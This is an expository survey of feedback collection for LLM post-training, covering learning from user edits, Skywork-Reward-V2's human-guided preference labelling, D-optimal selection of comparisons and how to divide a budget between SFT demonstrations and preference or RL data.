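Every user in the experiments was a language model. The two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes, come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). The user has different preferences for each type of document. For example, an email based on a paper summary should be structured and respectful, with a professional greeting and closing. The assistant isn't told the preferences or the document type, so it has to work out from the text which style the user will want.

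Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the drafts, and Qwen3 32B edited them. A "strong" user applied every preference for the document, and a "weak" user applied a random selection. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each kind of user, then trained separate models on each set. They tested every model with a strong user, over 200 rounds and with three random seeds.

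The table shows the average number of changes per word of the response, so lower is better. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the users in the training data. In each cell, the first number is the result when Qwen3 32B also played the test user, and the second is for Llama 3.3 70B as the test user. The worst gap is the furthest a method fell behind the best one in any setting.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Worst gap |
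|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.74 / 0.67 |
| SFT | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.51 |
| DPO | 1.08 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.87 / 0.78 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.10 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.16 / 0.09 |

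The SFT results matched the theory. On summaries, training on complete edits cut editing by more than 40 percent, while training on partial edits hardly reduced it. DPO did no worse with weak users than with strong ones, but its results on summaries were poor with both, and with strong users they were worse than no training. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off repeated text before scoring, but this may not have removed all the damage. They also chose every method's settings by how well the model predicted held-out edits. This is the SFT objective, so it may not have picked the best DPO models.

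The early ensemble did far better on summaries than either loss alone. On emails from weak users, it was much worse than DPO and only slightly better than no training. The late ensemble was not the best method in any setting. On emails from strong users, with the original test user, it averaged slightly worse than all three models it selected from, though its results varied a lot between seeds. With the new test user, it did better there than SFT but worse than the other two. Its advantage is that it avoids the worst results, but even there its lead over the early ensemble (0.159 to 0.161 with the original test user, and 0.086 to 0.096 with the new one) is smaller than the variation between seeds.

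The trained models kept most of their advantage when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen3 32B as the test user. But the new user had the same hidden preferences and differed only in how it edited, so the test doesn't measure how well a model trained on one group's edits would serve people with different preferences.

### Choosing the loss after labelling

An edit provides a corrected target, which a comparison of two responses does not, and it can also be used as a preference for the edited version over the draft. If the developer keeps the prompt, the draft and the edited version, they can decide after labelling whether to train with a supervised or a preference loss, and can change that choice for the next model. If they discard the draft, they can use the edit only as a target.

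The experiments suggest training with several losses and comparing how much editing each model's responses need. The theory also suggests a check that takes less work, though nobody has tested it. The developer could give a sample of edited responses to a second editor. If the second editor changes little, the edits are probably complete enough for SFT. If they change a lot, preferences may be the safer signal, since an edit can improve a response without making it a good target.

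A developer can also use edits without training the model. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a written description of the user's preferences from each edit, retrieve the descriptions for similar documents, and add them to the prompt. This reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. When the researchers instead inferred a single description for all summaries, the user had to edit more than if the system had learned nothing from the edits.

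### When an edit is a poor label

Developers can keep open the choice of how to use edits at little cost when users make them for their own purposes. If the developer has to pay for the edits, that flexibility may not be worth the price, since the median edit in the onPanda experiment took twice as long as ranking four responses. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit costs $6 and a comparison costs $2. A developer who bought 10,000 edits and used them only as preferences would spend $60,000, enough to buy 30,000 comparisons.

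A different problem with free edits is that users stop editing when the text is good enough for them. If Friday were the wrong date and Sam missed it, SFT would train the model on the error. DPO would give the model no signal about the date, which is the same in both versions, and the cost would be too low. The log would also record a cost of zero for an unedited draft, whether it was perfect or Sam gave up on it and phoned Dana.

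Users also add facts that the model could not have known. Sam's prompt didn't mention that the report would be two days late, so a model trained on this edit may learn to invent the length of a delay. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 notes that an AI product had drafted from recorded conversations with patients and that clinicians had then edited. They estimate that in more than 45 percent of the notes, clinicians added something that the model's input didn't support.

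Those notes are private, so the researchers built a similar dataset from public hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the summaries clinicians had written. SFT on the edited drafts brought all three models' summaries closer to the clinicians', but made them less faithful to the records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

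Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 classify each change and undo the unsupported ones before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten patients judged the untrained model more faithful than the model trained on raw edits in eight cases, but more faithful than the model trained on filtered edits in only one. The filter is imperfect. In the cases checked for one of the models, it agreed with clinicians roughly 78 percent of the time about whether a change was supported.

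In Sam's email, such a filter would remove "two days" and keep the new greeting and sign-off. This would correct all three signals, since the preference also rewards the invented detail and the cost includes two changes that the model could not have avoided.

Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that reflected personal style, such as "Kind regards". That makes sense for a model that serves everyone, but in the email and summary experiments the model had to learn those preferences. Whether an edit is noise or a useful label therefore depends partly on who will use the model.

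Finally, the two versions may be nearly identical. Sam's draft and edit share 12 words, so the pair can teach the model about greetings and sign-offs but not about whether the email should explain the delay. Small differences can still be useful. CH-Wang and colleagues found that small, targeted revisions worked better than both full rewrites and ordinary comparisons. But those revisions addressed passages that annotators had marked, whereas a user's edit may be small only because the user was in a hurry.

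## Skywork-Reward-V2: sending to humans the comparisons a reward model gets wrong

A developer collecting comparisons must decide who makes each one. An LLM judge is far cheaper than a person, but its biases recur in every label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how Skywork AI divided the work between people and LLM judges when it cleaned up 40 million existing preference pairs.

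People verified a small set of pairs, and a reward model's errors on that set determined which other pairs needed new labels. Language models wrote most of those labels, using the human-verified pairs as examples, so people didn't have to read every pair that was difficult for the reward model.

### What people verified

The pairs came from more than 40 public datasets, and over 99 percent contained prompts or responses written by language models. For each pair that might need labelling, language models first noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a response, and how to judge the pair. For the question about the spoons, the guidance on judging the pair might be to put correct physics above length.

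Annotators then chose the better response. They could use search engines and LLMs, and had to search the web when checking facts, but could not let an LLM make the decision. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those with no clear winner.

The human-verified pairs formed the gold set, and the pairs labelled by LLMs formed the silver set. In the loop, Skywork trained its reward model on silver pairs and tested it on gold ones.

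### From one error to eight new labels

For each gold pair, the developers calculated $p$, the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. This probability determines $k$, the number of similar pairs to retrieve from the unverified pool:

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

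| $p$ | Reward model's prediction | Pairs retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Wrong, and confident | 8 |
| 0.45 | Wrong, but nearly undecided | 8 |
| 0.55 | Right, but nearly undecided | 4 |
| 0.80 | Right | 2 |
| 0.95 | Right, and confident | 1 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 retrieves eight pairs for each gold pair the reward model gets wrong and between one and four for each it gets right. If the model is right on three quarters of the gold pairs, and those lead to two retrieved pairs each on average, the errors still account for 57 percent of the retrieved pairs.

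Suppose the gold set contains two answers about the spoons. One is short and correct, and the other is long, neatly formatted and wrong about the temperature. People chose the short one, but the reward model gives it 1.2 points and the long one 2.0. Then $p$ is about 0.31, and the method retrieves eight neighbours for the pair.

In one neighbouring pair, the question is why a tiled floor feels colder than a carpet, and the original label marks a long, wrong answer as the better one. Several LLMs judge this pair again. Their prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with human labels, including the spoon pair. Each LLM votes several times, and the pipeline combines the votes across models to limit the effect of any one model's bias.

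If the LLMs choose the short answer, they contradict the original label. Skywork tested both dropping such pairs and keeping them with the responses swapped. After retraining on the new labels, the reward model might give the short spoon answer 2.0 and the long one 1.2. This would raise $p$ to 0.69, and the next round would retrieve only three neighbours for the spoon pair.

Skywork ran eight rounds. It searched for neighbours by comparing conversations and the LLMs' notes but not the responses, so a neighbour could be about the same topic without containing the same kind of mistake.

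### Selecting millions of pairs by agreement

The loop covered about a million pairs. To filter the rest without more human work, Skywork trained another reward model, the gold model, only on human-verified pairs. Skywork kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the loop's best reward model or the LLM judges.

| Loop's model | LLM judges | Gold model | Result |
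|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | Not needed | Agrees | Keep |
| Disagrees | Agree | Agrees | Keep |
| Disagrees | Disagree | Agrees | Discard |
| Agrees | Not needed | Disagrees | Discard |

The loop's model counted as agreeing with a label if it gave the labelled winner any probability above 0.5. Skipping the LLM judges in those cases saved money, because a small reward model is much cheaper to run than a group of large LLMs.

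The pipeline kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. People had verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2 percent of the number kept. The true figure may be much lower, because fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At Skywork's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, those labels would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000. Some of the researchers annotated without pay, so another developer might have to spend more.

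### How much the human labels added

Skywork repeated the loop without human guidance, using only LLMs and the best reward model to filter the same pairs. The table shows average scores on reward-model benchmarks, from an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs.

| Training data | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without people | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
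| Filtered without people, plus swapped pairs | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus swapped pairs | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points by the last round. Recovering rejected pairs by swapping their responses added another 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. However, the human-guided training data included the gold pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of human labels as training data from their value as examples for LLMs.

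A test of a single round separates these effects better. Filtering by LLMs alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the LLMs similar gold pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over plain LLM annotation, so the examples provided part of the benefit of human work at far lower cost.

The gain from human annotation depended largely on the annotators' tools. In another test, people who received only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. People who also had the LLMs' notes raised it by 1.1, and those who followed the full protocol, which included search engines and LLM assistants, raised it by 3.2. Each set of labels covered a different subset of pairs, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the unaided annotators may have added nothing.

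### Benchmark results in 2025

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks in 2025. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An experimental version that also learned from swapped pairs reached 88.6. The comparison doesn't cover reward models released since.

More data alone would not have produced this gain. A reward model trained in the same way on HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2, and one trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets combined averaged 68.9. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs from the early version of Skywork's dataset was enough to outperform the 70-billion-parameter model.

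Skywork also combined the LLMs from its annotation process into a single judge. It averaged 86.0, almost the same as the 8B reward model, but was much better on the two benchmarks that test correctness and worse on the other five. Most benchmark labels were synthetic or automatic, so Liu and colleagues also measured agreement with people on a private test set. The reward model matched the human choice on 81.2 percent of pairs, and GPT-4o matched it on 74.3 percent.

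The improvement carried over to training language models. After SFT, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four tests of open-ended responses. Reinforcement learning raised this to 34.4 with Skywork's earlier 27B reward model, and to 40.9 when the new 8B reward model was used instead.

### Choosing comparisons by expected information

Skywork needed human labels to discover where its reward model was wrong. A statistical method can choose comparisons before anyone labels them by estimating how much each would reveal about the reward model's parameters. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies this idea to the last layer of a reward model, which calculates the score as a weighted sum of features.

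Let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $\hat p_i$ the current model's probability that one will win. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data can determine the weights, is

$$\mathcal{I}=\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}$$

With a single feature whose weight is 1, each comparison contributes $\hat p(1-\hat p)d^2$. Two nearly identical responses with $d=0.1$ contribute 0.0025, because we learn little whichever wins. At $d=2$ the contribution is 0.42, but at $d=5$ it falls to 0.17, because the winner is almost certain in advance. The most useful comparison is between responses that differ noticeably but have no obvious winner.

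With many features, the method searches for the batch that gives $\mathcal{I}$ the largest determinant, a criterion statisticians call D-optimal design. This leads to a varied batch, because fifty comparisons that all test the effect of length would provide little information about accuracy or tone. A variant also counts the information from pairs that already have labels, to avoid collecting the same information again.

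Shen and colleagues compared eight selection strategies on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using responses from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the two D-optimal methods generally ranked responses more accurately for the same number of labels, and their results varied less between runs. A simpler rule that chose the pairs with $\hat p$ closest to 0.5 was less reliable. The D-optimal methods also did better with small batches and frequent retraining. Retraining took only a few minutes because the reward model was a small network running on stored features.

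All the labels in this experiment came from existing reward models, which label consistently. People get tired, and they often disagree about close pairs, as in HelpSteer3, so the advantage of choosing hard comparisons could be smaller with human annotators.

### Errors the model makes confidently

Any method that relies on a model's confidence can miss errors made with high confidence. If a reward model wrongly gives a long answer a 0.99 chance of winning, a method that chooses uncertain pairs will skip that comparison. D-optimal design will probably skip it too, because $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is only about 0.01.

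Skywork's loop avoids this problem within the gold set, because it measures confidence against a human choice. When the model is confidently wrong, the human choice gets a low $p$, and the loop retrieves the full eight neighbours. But if the gold set has no questions about drug interactions, for example, the loop won't reveal that the model confidently prefers dangerous answers on that subject. The annotators preferred objective, uncontroversial pairs, so gaps are more likely in matters of taste.

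Confident errors are a greater risk in the automatic stage. If the original label favours a long, wrong answer and both reward models share the bias towards length, the pair stays and no person or LLM checks it. Liu and colleagues had people judge random samples of the pairs that different filters kept or swapped. The table shows how often people agreed with the resulting labels.

| Filter | Kept pairs | Swapped pairs |
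|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models together | 71% | 60% |
| Loop's model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Loop's model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

The gold model accounts for most of the improvement, so training one model only on human labels was worthwhile. People still disagreed with 14 percent of the kept pairs. If that rate held across the final dataset, they would disagree with about 3.6 million pairs, though some of those disagreements would be matters of taste. Skywork didn't publish the sample sizes.

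Labels on which LLMs agree also contain errors. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four people checked 50 pairs on which three LLM judges had agreed and 50 on which they had split. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched 77.4 percent of the unanimous labels and 57.9 percent of the split ones. Sending people only the split decisions would have left more than a fifth of the unanimous labels uncorrected. A developer can guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree, and adding any mislabelled pairs to the gold set with corrected labels.

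### When human comparisons are still worth buying

At small budgets, synthetic data may be better value. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on human or synthetic preference data that cost the same. A human pair was priced at $1.30, and a synthetic pair at about one cent for general helpfulness or two cents for summaries. At those prices, $400 buys about 300 human pairs or 39,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

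Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where the researchers tested both, up to $1,000. The benefit of synthetic data then levelled off. Two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness when trained on $13,000 of human data from HelpSteer3. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Training on $300 of human data lowered one model's win rate from 0.41 to 0.20, and the model needed about 6,000 pairs to recover.

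The result doesn't isolate the effect of who chose between the responses, because the synthetic data's prompts and responses differed too. The models also learned to imitate the chosen responses, so they could benefit from the synthetic data's better writing even if its labels were poor. An LLM judged the results and may have favoured text written by another LLM, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

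Banerjee and colleagues also found that mixing human and synthetic data generally did worse than using the better source alone. Driss, Frick and colleagues got a different result in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) by weighting each pair individually. They trained a reward model, calculated how a small change in each pair's weight would affect the model's loss on a trusted target set, and adjusted the weights to reduce that loss. The weighted mixture of human labels and labels from Gemini 3 Flash outperformed both the human labels alone and the same mixture with equal weights. The method needs several thousand trusted examples, which serve much the same purpose as Skywork's gold set.

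Human comparisons are most valuable when LLM judges share a preference that people don't. In Ai, Liu and colleagues' *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They preferred an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer and a labelled one after the answer. Seven of eight leading LLM judges preferred the advertisement after the answer in both cases, and the eighth did so only when it was labelled. Because nearly all the judges shared this bias towards placing unlabelled advertisements after the answer, a majority vote among them couldn't correct it.

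Ai and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B on the human comparisons. For unlabelled advertisements, its accuracy at predicting whether people would choose one version, the other or a tie rose from 36.5 to 55.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for the best of the eight judges. For labelled ones, it reached 50.5 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for the best judge. The gains are modest and come from one narrow task with 258 conversations, but they show that a small model trained on human comparisons can predict people's choices better than much larger judges.

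When the judge lacks information, the developer may be able to fix the problem by supplying it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people and LLM judges reacted differently to some features of long answers with citations, including inconsistencies in the citations. It recommends letting the judge open the cited documents, as a person could. If people and the judge still disagree, the developer has a better reason to pay for human comparisons.

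## Dividing a fixed budget between demonstrations and preferences

Before dividing comparisons between people and language models, as Skywork did, a developer has to decide how much to spend on comparisons and how much on demonstrations for SFT. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) tested different splits of a fixed budget between the two. Its experiments cover only the overall mix of labels and don't show which prompts should get a demonstration and which a comparison.

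### A thousand training runs

The researchers imagined a developer who wants to improve a base model at one skill. The developer has prompts but no labels, and pays only for the labels. They tested four skills: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following checkable instructions and solving school arithmetic problems. They used GPT-4o to compare the summaries and helpful answers with reference responses, and measured instruction following with IFEval and arithmetic with GSM8K.

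The study split budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and the preference training that followed it. SFT's share was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Most runs used DPO, and some used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a related method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. The study included more than 1,000 runs on Llama and Qwen models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

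Below about 1,000 examples, supervised finetuning (SFT) on demonstrations alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, mixtures of demonstrations and preference pairs did better, and the best mixtures contained more preference data. On summaries, helpfulness and arithmetic, 5,000 examples split into 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs worked as well as 20,000 split into 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs, even though the larger budget had more of both.

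In *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, Raghavendra explains that each preference carries a weaker signal than a demonstration, but that further demonstrations bring only small gains for their price. Llama 2's developers had shifted their effort to comparisons for a similar reason. Mixing the two didn't always bring a large advantage, and on arithmetic even the best mixture was only modestly better than supervised fine-tuning alone.

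The 1,000-example threshold applies to a single skill, because the researchers trained separate models for each one. A developer with 20,000 examples spread evenly over 40 skills has only 500 for each. The study doesn't show whether such a developer should follow the advice for small budgets or for large ones, since training on one skill may improve others.

### Why DPO needs some demonstrations first

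Less SFT was often better, but skipping it entirely was usually a mistake. When DPO started directly from a base model, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model eventually improved on summaries and instructions but made only modest progress on arithmetic. The researchers call this difficulty in starting without SFT the cold-start problem.

Using less than 10 percent of the budget for SFT before preference training improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20 percent. Instruction following improved more gradually as the share of SFT increased.

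The table illustrates what changed by describing four models' answers to one GSM8K question. It also gives each model's average response length over 50 test questions. In the question, two pairs of heels cost $33 and $66, together $5 less than a pair of boots, so the boots cost $104.

| Training examples | Answer to the boots question | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working | 289 |
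| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 | 426 |
| 10,000 preferences | Repeats the same line of working and gives no answer | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 preferences | Clear steps and the right answer, $104 | 446 |

The demonstrations taught the model to work through the problem in the required format. In this example, the preferences then helped it get the answer right. Without the demonstrations, preference training produced longer, often rambling responses.

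DPO's reference model helps explain the difference. DPO's ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward implied by the preferences. A response that the reference model almost never gives therefore needs a very large reward to become common.

Suppose a base model shows its working in 1 percent of responses, and the reward learned from preferences is 0.3 higher for these responses than for bare answers. At $\beta=0.1$, preference training multiplies the odds of showing working by $e^3$, or about 20, but this raises the probability to only 17 percent. If a little SFT first raises the probability to 90 percent, the SFT model becomes the reference, and the same preferences raise it above 99 percent. The model then needs little further change to adopt the format, so preference training can mainly improve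 the accuracy of the working.

In this invented case, halving $\beta$ would let the base model reach 80 percent without any SFT. But when Raghavendra and colleagues lowered $\beta$ in their experiments, arithmetic improved only slightly, so the penalty probably isn't the whole explanation.

Another possible cause is how the arithmetic preferences were made. The responses came from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations. If both responses in a pair show their working, the pair does little to teach a base model to do so, because DPO trains only on the difference between them. The runs without SFT therefore also depended on 1,000 demonstrations that weren't counted in the budget.

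### What demonstrations and preferences cost

These budgets count examples, which assumes that a demonstration and a preference cost the same. For the arithmetic data, which was created with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 at February 2025 prices, about twice the $0.0011 for a preference.

One paper cites estimates for human labels of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration (Kiela and colleagues, 2021) and $0.67 per preference (Lee and colleagues, 2024). It describes the ratio of demonstration cost to preference cost as between 2:1 and 1:1, but the figures give 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, so a demonstration could be cheaper than a preference. The estimates come from separate projects, and either price could differ for a new task.

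Banerjee and colleagues got their higher price of $1.30 per human preference by dividing at least $60,000 in crowdworker payments by roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples and taking a figure at the low end. At that price, even a $1.00 demonstration is cheaper than a preference. But human demonstrations for difficult subjects could cost far more, because someone has to know the answer and write it out.

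The price of synthetic preferences depends heavily on the procedure. Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness pairs cost about $0.01 each because an LLM judge voted 32 times on every pair. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 total. With one vote per pair, each would have cost about $0.0005, but the labels would have been less reliable.

Raghavendra and colleagues left the cost of computation out of their budgets. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75, or about $0.0002 per example. (They give $0.00001, which doesn't match those figures.) The computing cost per example is negligible compared with the price of a human label, but it is about a sixth of the price of one of their synthetic preferences.

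To turn a budget into labels, let $B$ be the amount of money, $r$ the share for SFT, and $c_s$ and $c_p$ the prices of a demonstration and a preference. Then

$$n_s=\frac{rB}{c_s},\qquad n_p=\frac{(1-r)B}{c_p}$$

Suppose a developer has a budget of 10,000 units, where one unit buys one preference, and spends a quarter of it on demonstrations for SFT. If a demonstration costs two units, the developer gets 1,250 demonstrations and 7,500 preferences. At $0.67 per unit, the whole budget is $6,700. The table shows how many demonstrations the same quarter buys at other price ratios.

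| Price of a demonstration : price of a preference | Demonstrations | Preferences | Demonstrations as a share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 250 | 7,500 | 3% |
| 5:1 | 500 | 7,500 | 6% |
| 2:1 | 1,250 | 7,500 | 14% |
| 1:1 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 25% |
| 1:5 | 12,500 | 7,500 | 63% |

Raghavendra and colleagues simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 on arithmetic and instruction following. At most ratios, buying some demonstrations first and then spending more of the budget on preferences worked better. Spending more on demonstrations helped only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences.

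A rule such as "spend 10 percent on SFT" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean 10 percent of the examples or 10 percent of the money. In the boots example, SFT used 1,000 of 10,000 examples. If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a preference comparison, 1,000 demonstrations would use up the entire budget of 10,000 units, while 10 percent of the money would buy only 100. It is probably safer to estimate how many demonstrations the model needs to learn the format, buy those, and then decide how to spend the rest.

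### How much the exact split matters

A later study suggests that developers have considerable room for error when choosing a split. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tested the same five shares on the same four skills, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, shares covering 55 to 75 percent of the possible range came within 10 percent of the best score.

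This is consistent with the earlier finding that a good split can match four times as much data, because performance improves slowly at large budgets. If the best split scores 80, any score of at least 72 is within the 10 percent tolerance. A split that scores 76 therefore counts as nearly optimal, but if each doubling of the data adds two points, the best split could reach 76 with a quarter of the budget. A developer with expensive labels should choose a much smaller tolerance than 10 percent.

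Wang and colleagues also found that a wider range of splits generally worked well for larger models. This is partly because the range is defined by a 10 percent margin, which is larger in absolute terms when the score is higher. The range also widened as demonstrations became more expensive relative to preferences, in tests with price ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. They analysed only budgets of at least 5,000 examples because smaller ones gave unstable results, so they didn't test the earlier finding that SFT alone is best below 1,000.

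The practical advice is to try all five shares on the smallest model in a family, find those that score within 5 to 10 percent of the best, and use the midpoint of that range for the larger model. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen share scored within 5 percent of the best in 94.3 percent of cases and within 10 percent in 97.1 percent. These rates are less impressive than they look, because more than half of all possible shares would usually score within 10 percent of the best.

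The procedure saves computation but not labels. For a budget of 10,000 examples, the trial with 100 percent SFT needs 10,000 demonstrations and the trial with none needs 10,000 preferences, so the developer would have to buy twice the planned number of labels before learning how to divide the budget. The procedure makes more sense when both datasets already exist, or when the developer will use the result for many later projects. Trials with fewer labels would be cheaper, but the best split may change as the budget grows.

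### Splitting the budget with a verifier

*Balancing the Budget* includes no experiments with verifiers. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their study using GRPO instead of DPO, with rewards from verifiers or reward models. They again found a wide range of acceptable splits, though results fluctuated more, especially on helpfulness.

*EvoLM* (2025) divided 100,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and found that the best split depended on the task. On tasks like those in training, accuracy rose with the share of SFT until that share reached about 70 percent, then levelled off. On other kinds of reasoning, the models did best with 10 percent SFT, the lowest share tested.

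In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 20,000 examples of protein function prediction. Their reinforcement learning rewarded success at the task. The table shows F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) for species seen in training and species left out.

| Share of examples for SFT | Familiar species | New species |
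|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 0.32 |

As with DPO, a small amount of SFT was much better than none. Unlike in *EvoLM*, 20 percent SFT was best for familiar species too. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since 40 percent SFT did worse than both 20 and 50 percent. Moving from 80 to 100 percent SFT had a far larger effect, so even a modest amount of reinforcement learning seems to have been essential on this task.

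Reinforcement learning can also add almost nothing. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in other AI models' training. A program graded the answers and gave partial credit. The model scored 31 out of 100 on the hard test before training and 83 after SFT on 1,200 demonstrations. Sixty steps of GRPO then added 0.2 points, which could be chance, and 0.3 points on a separate test with unfamiliar wording and variants. Without the demonstrations, GRPO raised the untrained model's scores by 1.6 points on the hard test and 3.0 on the separate test.

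One possible reason is that on 95 of the 160 hard tasks the SFT model had not fully solved, all three of its test responses received the same score, and a group of equal scores gives GRPO no training signal. Before paying for reinforcement learning, a developer can sample several responses to each prompt from the SFT model and score them. If the scores vary, training can favour the better attempts, but if the responses are all equally wrong, a new kind of demonstration may help more.

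Sagtani and Garg's result may favour SFT unusually strongly because the program that created the tasks also supplied flawless demonstrations, and the reinforcement learning was brief. They also added reinforcement learning after a fixed amount of SFT, so they didn't test replacing some of the demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

Developers also have to choose how long to train on the demonstrations. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that switching to reinforcement learning too early limited the final scores. It recommends continuing SFT until the loss on held-out examples stabilizes, but stopping before severe overfitting. This is compatible with a small share of SFT data, because a developer can train on the same demonstrations several times.

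After strong SFT, a short round of reinforcement learning may be enough. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model averaged 59.2 on unfamiliar tasks when its reinforcement learning was stopped after 50 steps, compared with 59.9 after the full run.

None of these splits translates directly into money. *EvoLM* and Fesser and colleagues count a demonstration and a reinforcement learning example equally, but the latter may need only a prompt and a known answer, while a demonstration needs a full response. If a verifier costs $F$ to build, $c_v$ is the price of each checkable prompt including its rollouts, and $n_v$ is the number of prompts, the budget becomes

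$$B=F+c_s n_s+c_v n_v$$

Suppose the verifier costs $8,000, a demonstration $2 and a checkable prompt $0.50. A $20,000 budget could cover either 10,000 demonstrations or the verifier plus 1,000 demonstrations and 20,000 prompts. On an $8,000 budget, the verifier would leave nothing for demonstrations or prompts. Fixed costs therefore give small projects another reason to start with demonstrations, unless a suitable verifier already exists.

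### If the developer buys edits instead

Raghavendra and colleagues used full responses for SFT and did not test edits. The price ratio could be quite different for edits. In the onPanda experiment, editing one response took about as long on average as ranking four. An edited response can also be used both as an SFT target and as half of a preference pair.

However, using the same prompts for SFT and preference training may reduce performance. Raghavendra and colleagues kept the two sets separate because reusing prompts had done so in early experiments. Banerjee and colleagues reused their data, training first on each pair's chosen response and then on the pair. Neither paper compares using edits twice with using separate demonstrations and preferences at the same price.

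Edits are unlikely to solve the cold-start problem cheaply. When a base model answers the boots question with just "$200", an editor has to write the entire solution. Once SFT has taught the model to show its working, its draft may contain only one wrong step, such as subtracting the $5 instead of adding it, which an editor can correct quickly.

The best split could also change if the developer collected new preferences during training. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on fixed sets of pairs, so the responses didn't come from the current version of the model. Fresh comparisons would target the errors the model still makes, which might justify spending a larger share of the budget on preferences. However, the developer would have to pay annotators again after each round.

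## A learned policy that picks the feedback type for each input

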